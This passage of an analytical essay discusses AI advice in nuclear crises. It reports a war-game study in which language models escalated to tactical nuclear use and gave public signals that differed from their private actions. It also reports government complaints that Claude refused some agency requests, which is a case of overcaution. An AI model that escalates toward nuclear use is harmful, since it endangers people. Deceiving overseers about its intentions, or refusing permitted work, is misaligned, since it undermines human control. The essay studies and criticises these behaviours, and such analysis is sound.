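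On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne ranked them on a numerical scale up to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

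In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in the disputed area. The next table gives the share of each model's games in which that model reached each level.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
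| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure may somewhat overstate actual use of tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks threatening strategic strikes above using a tactical weapon, so a model that went straight to the threat would seem to count as having crossed the tactical level even if it had fired nothing.

Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser but still extreme step that the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

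Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 most. Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest level per game (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 often made threats without acting on them, and forecast a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini's analysis included the possibility that such empty threats were hiding a real strike, but it still forecast only another threat. An AI adviser could fail in the same way, by identifying the correct danger in its analysis and then leaving it out of its prediction.

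Twelve games is a small sample, and even if deadlines had made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would have fallen in the deadline games about 3% of the time. A bigger problem, which Payne acknowledges, is that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios. Some of these involved a threat to the regime's survival or fear of a first strike, which would give a player more reason to escalate whether or not there was a deadline. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

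### Objections to the war games

The models' nuclear threats may have been role-play, written to fit the drama the prompts seemed to call for. Payne's prompts gave them a leader's personality, a rival and a contest to win, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. However, an armed force would also have to describe the enemy, the national goals and the urgency to its AI adviser. If wording alone can make a cautious adviser aggressive, the staff who write the prompts have more influence over the advice than they may realise. The neutral scenarios in the 2024 study also suggest that dramatic prompts are only part of the explanation.

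The models had nothing to lose, which is another objection to the simulation, but they would have nothing to lose in a real crisis either. Their lack of fear is therefore one of the more realistic parts of the simulation. People in a war game also have nothing to lose, but they would feel fear in a real crisis, and Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may depend partly on that fear. A model that could tell a test from a real crisis might still behave differently in each.

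The hardest objection to answer is that the games had no human staff. A real president would hear from generals, diplomats and intelligence officers, any of whom might reject a model's advice. Payne tested models as leaders, a role no government plans to give them, so the 95% can't be turned into a probability of war. A more useful experiment would compare how far teams of officers escalate when some have an AI adviser and others don't. It would need current models, since developers have replaced all three that Payne tested.

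The results still matter for advice because the United States, China and Russia are modernising their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars, according to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Payne's models treated tactical strikes as an ordinary step in a conflict and avoided only total war. An adviser that did the same would be most dangerous to a government that had such weapons ready.

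### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. The contract let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

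The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. He said the limits were about "how these particular models behave" and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

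The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

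Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence, and formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

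Agencies complied within days, including some whose work did not involve surveillance or autonomous weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise Claude.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its own. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade associations also filed a brief supporting the company. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* describes the institute's brief as the only one supporting the government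 in the appeal.

### Two courts, two answers

According to Anthropic's appeal brief, the company had to sue in two courts because the government had designated it under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

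The department had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't access the military's copies after delivery and can't see what users ask. It therefore could not have switched Claude off for the military as it switched off Fable in June.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority gave weight to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges concluded that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular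 overreach" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The two rulings concern different dangers as well as different laws. Lin considered whether Anthropic might sabotage its product and found no such danger. The appeals court was also concerned that a model might refuse a task, which could harm an operation even if nobody intended it. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This was a weak example, because the agency is civilian and was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

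Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the September ruling leaves the military and its contractors barred from using Claude.

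### Who should set the terms

The argument for letting the state set the terms is that voters can remove a president but not a technology executive. The America First Policy Institute objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Practical problems also support this view. According to the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander should not have to wait for a supplier's approval during an attack, so any limits need to be settled beforehand.

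The supplier, however, knows things about the model that the buyer may not. The department could test whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, which is a technical question separate from the political question of whether a democracy should ever use autonomous weapons. If a government punishes a supplier for pointing out a weakness, suppliers will report fewer of them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's related warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

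The state therefore has a better claim than the supplier to decide which lawful uses it wants, though the supplier should be free to warn it or decline to sell. Contracts protect the public poorly because a government that dislikes one company's limits can buy from another, so lasting limits would have to come from Congress.

The two limits at the centre of the dispute also barely addressed the nuclear danger that could arise from AI advice. Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for intelligence analysis, and the department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Neither side's terms covered what should happen when such an analysis reaches someone deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

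### Promises of human control

Seven states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording of these promises and has no entry for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop", in all cases, when "informing and executing the President’s decisions to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment" |
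| United States and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025 | Humans bear "ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under their control |
| United Kingdom, France and United States | August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" |
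| Russia (unofficial translation) | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |

Pakistan has told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

"Informing" is the most important word in these texts because it extends the American, British and French commitments to the information behind a decision. The joint statement by the United States and China covers only the decision itself, so a leader could satisfy it by ordering a nuclear strike on the basis of a briefing that no person had checked. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out such use.

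Even the broader wording is hard to apply to a briefing. Under the Defense Department's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets, but a briefing has no target. An analyst who skims an AI-written briefing and passes it on could count as a human in the loop, although the tool determined what the briefing contained.

The states have not agreed what any of these terms mean for AI tools, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the American and Chinese statement is political and not legally binding, and that both governments disclose little about AI in their nuclear systems. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* "wouldn’t call it an agreement", but considered it a success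 that both countries' accounts of the meeting contained the same sentence. There is some basis for further talks, since Chinese experts also worry that AI could speed up escalation and lead to nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

A treaty on AI decision support would be difficult to verify. Satellite images can reveal missile silos, but not whether a person or a program wrote a president's briefing. Some of the most useful precautions don't need a treaty. A government could keep one warning channel that uses no language model, label reports that rely on the same sensor, and let analysts see what an AI tool left out. It could also rehearse a crisis in which the tool is wrong. Each state has its own reason to take these precautions, because launching on a false alarm invites retaliation against its own cities.
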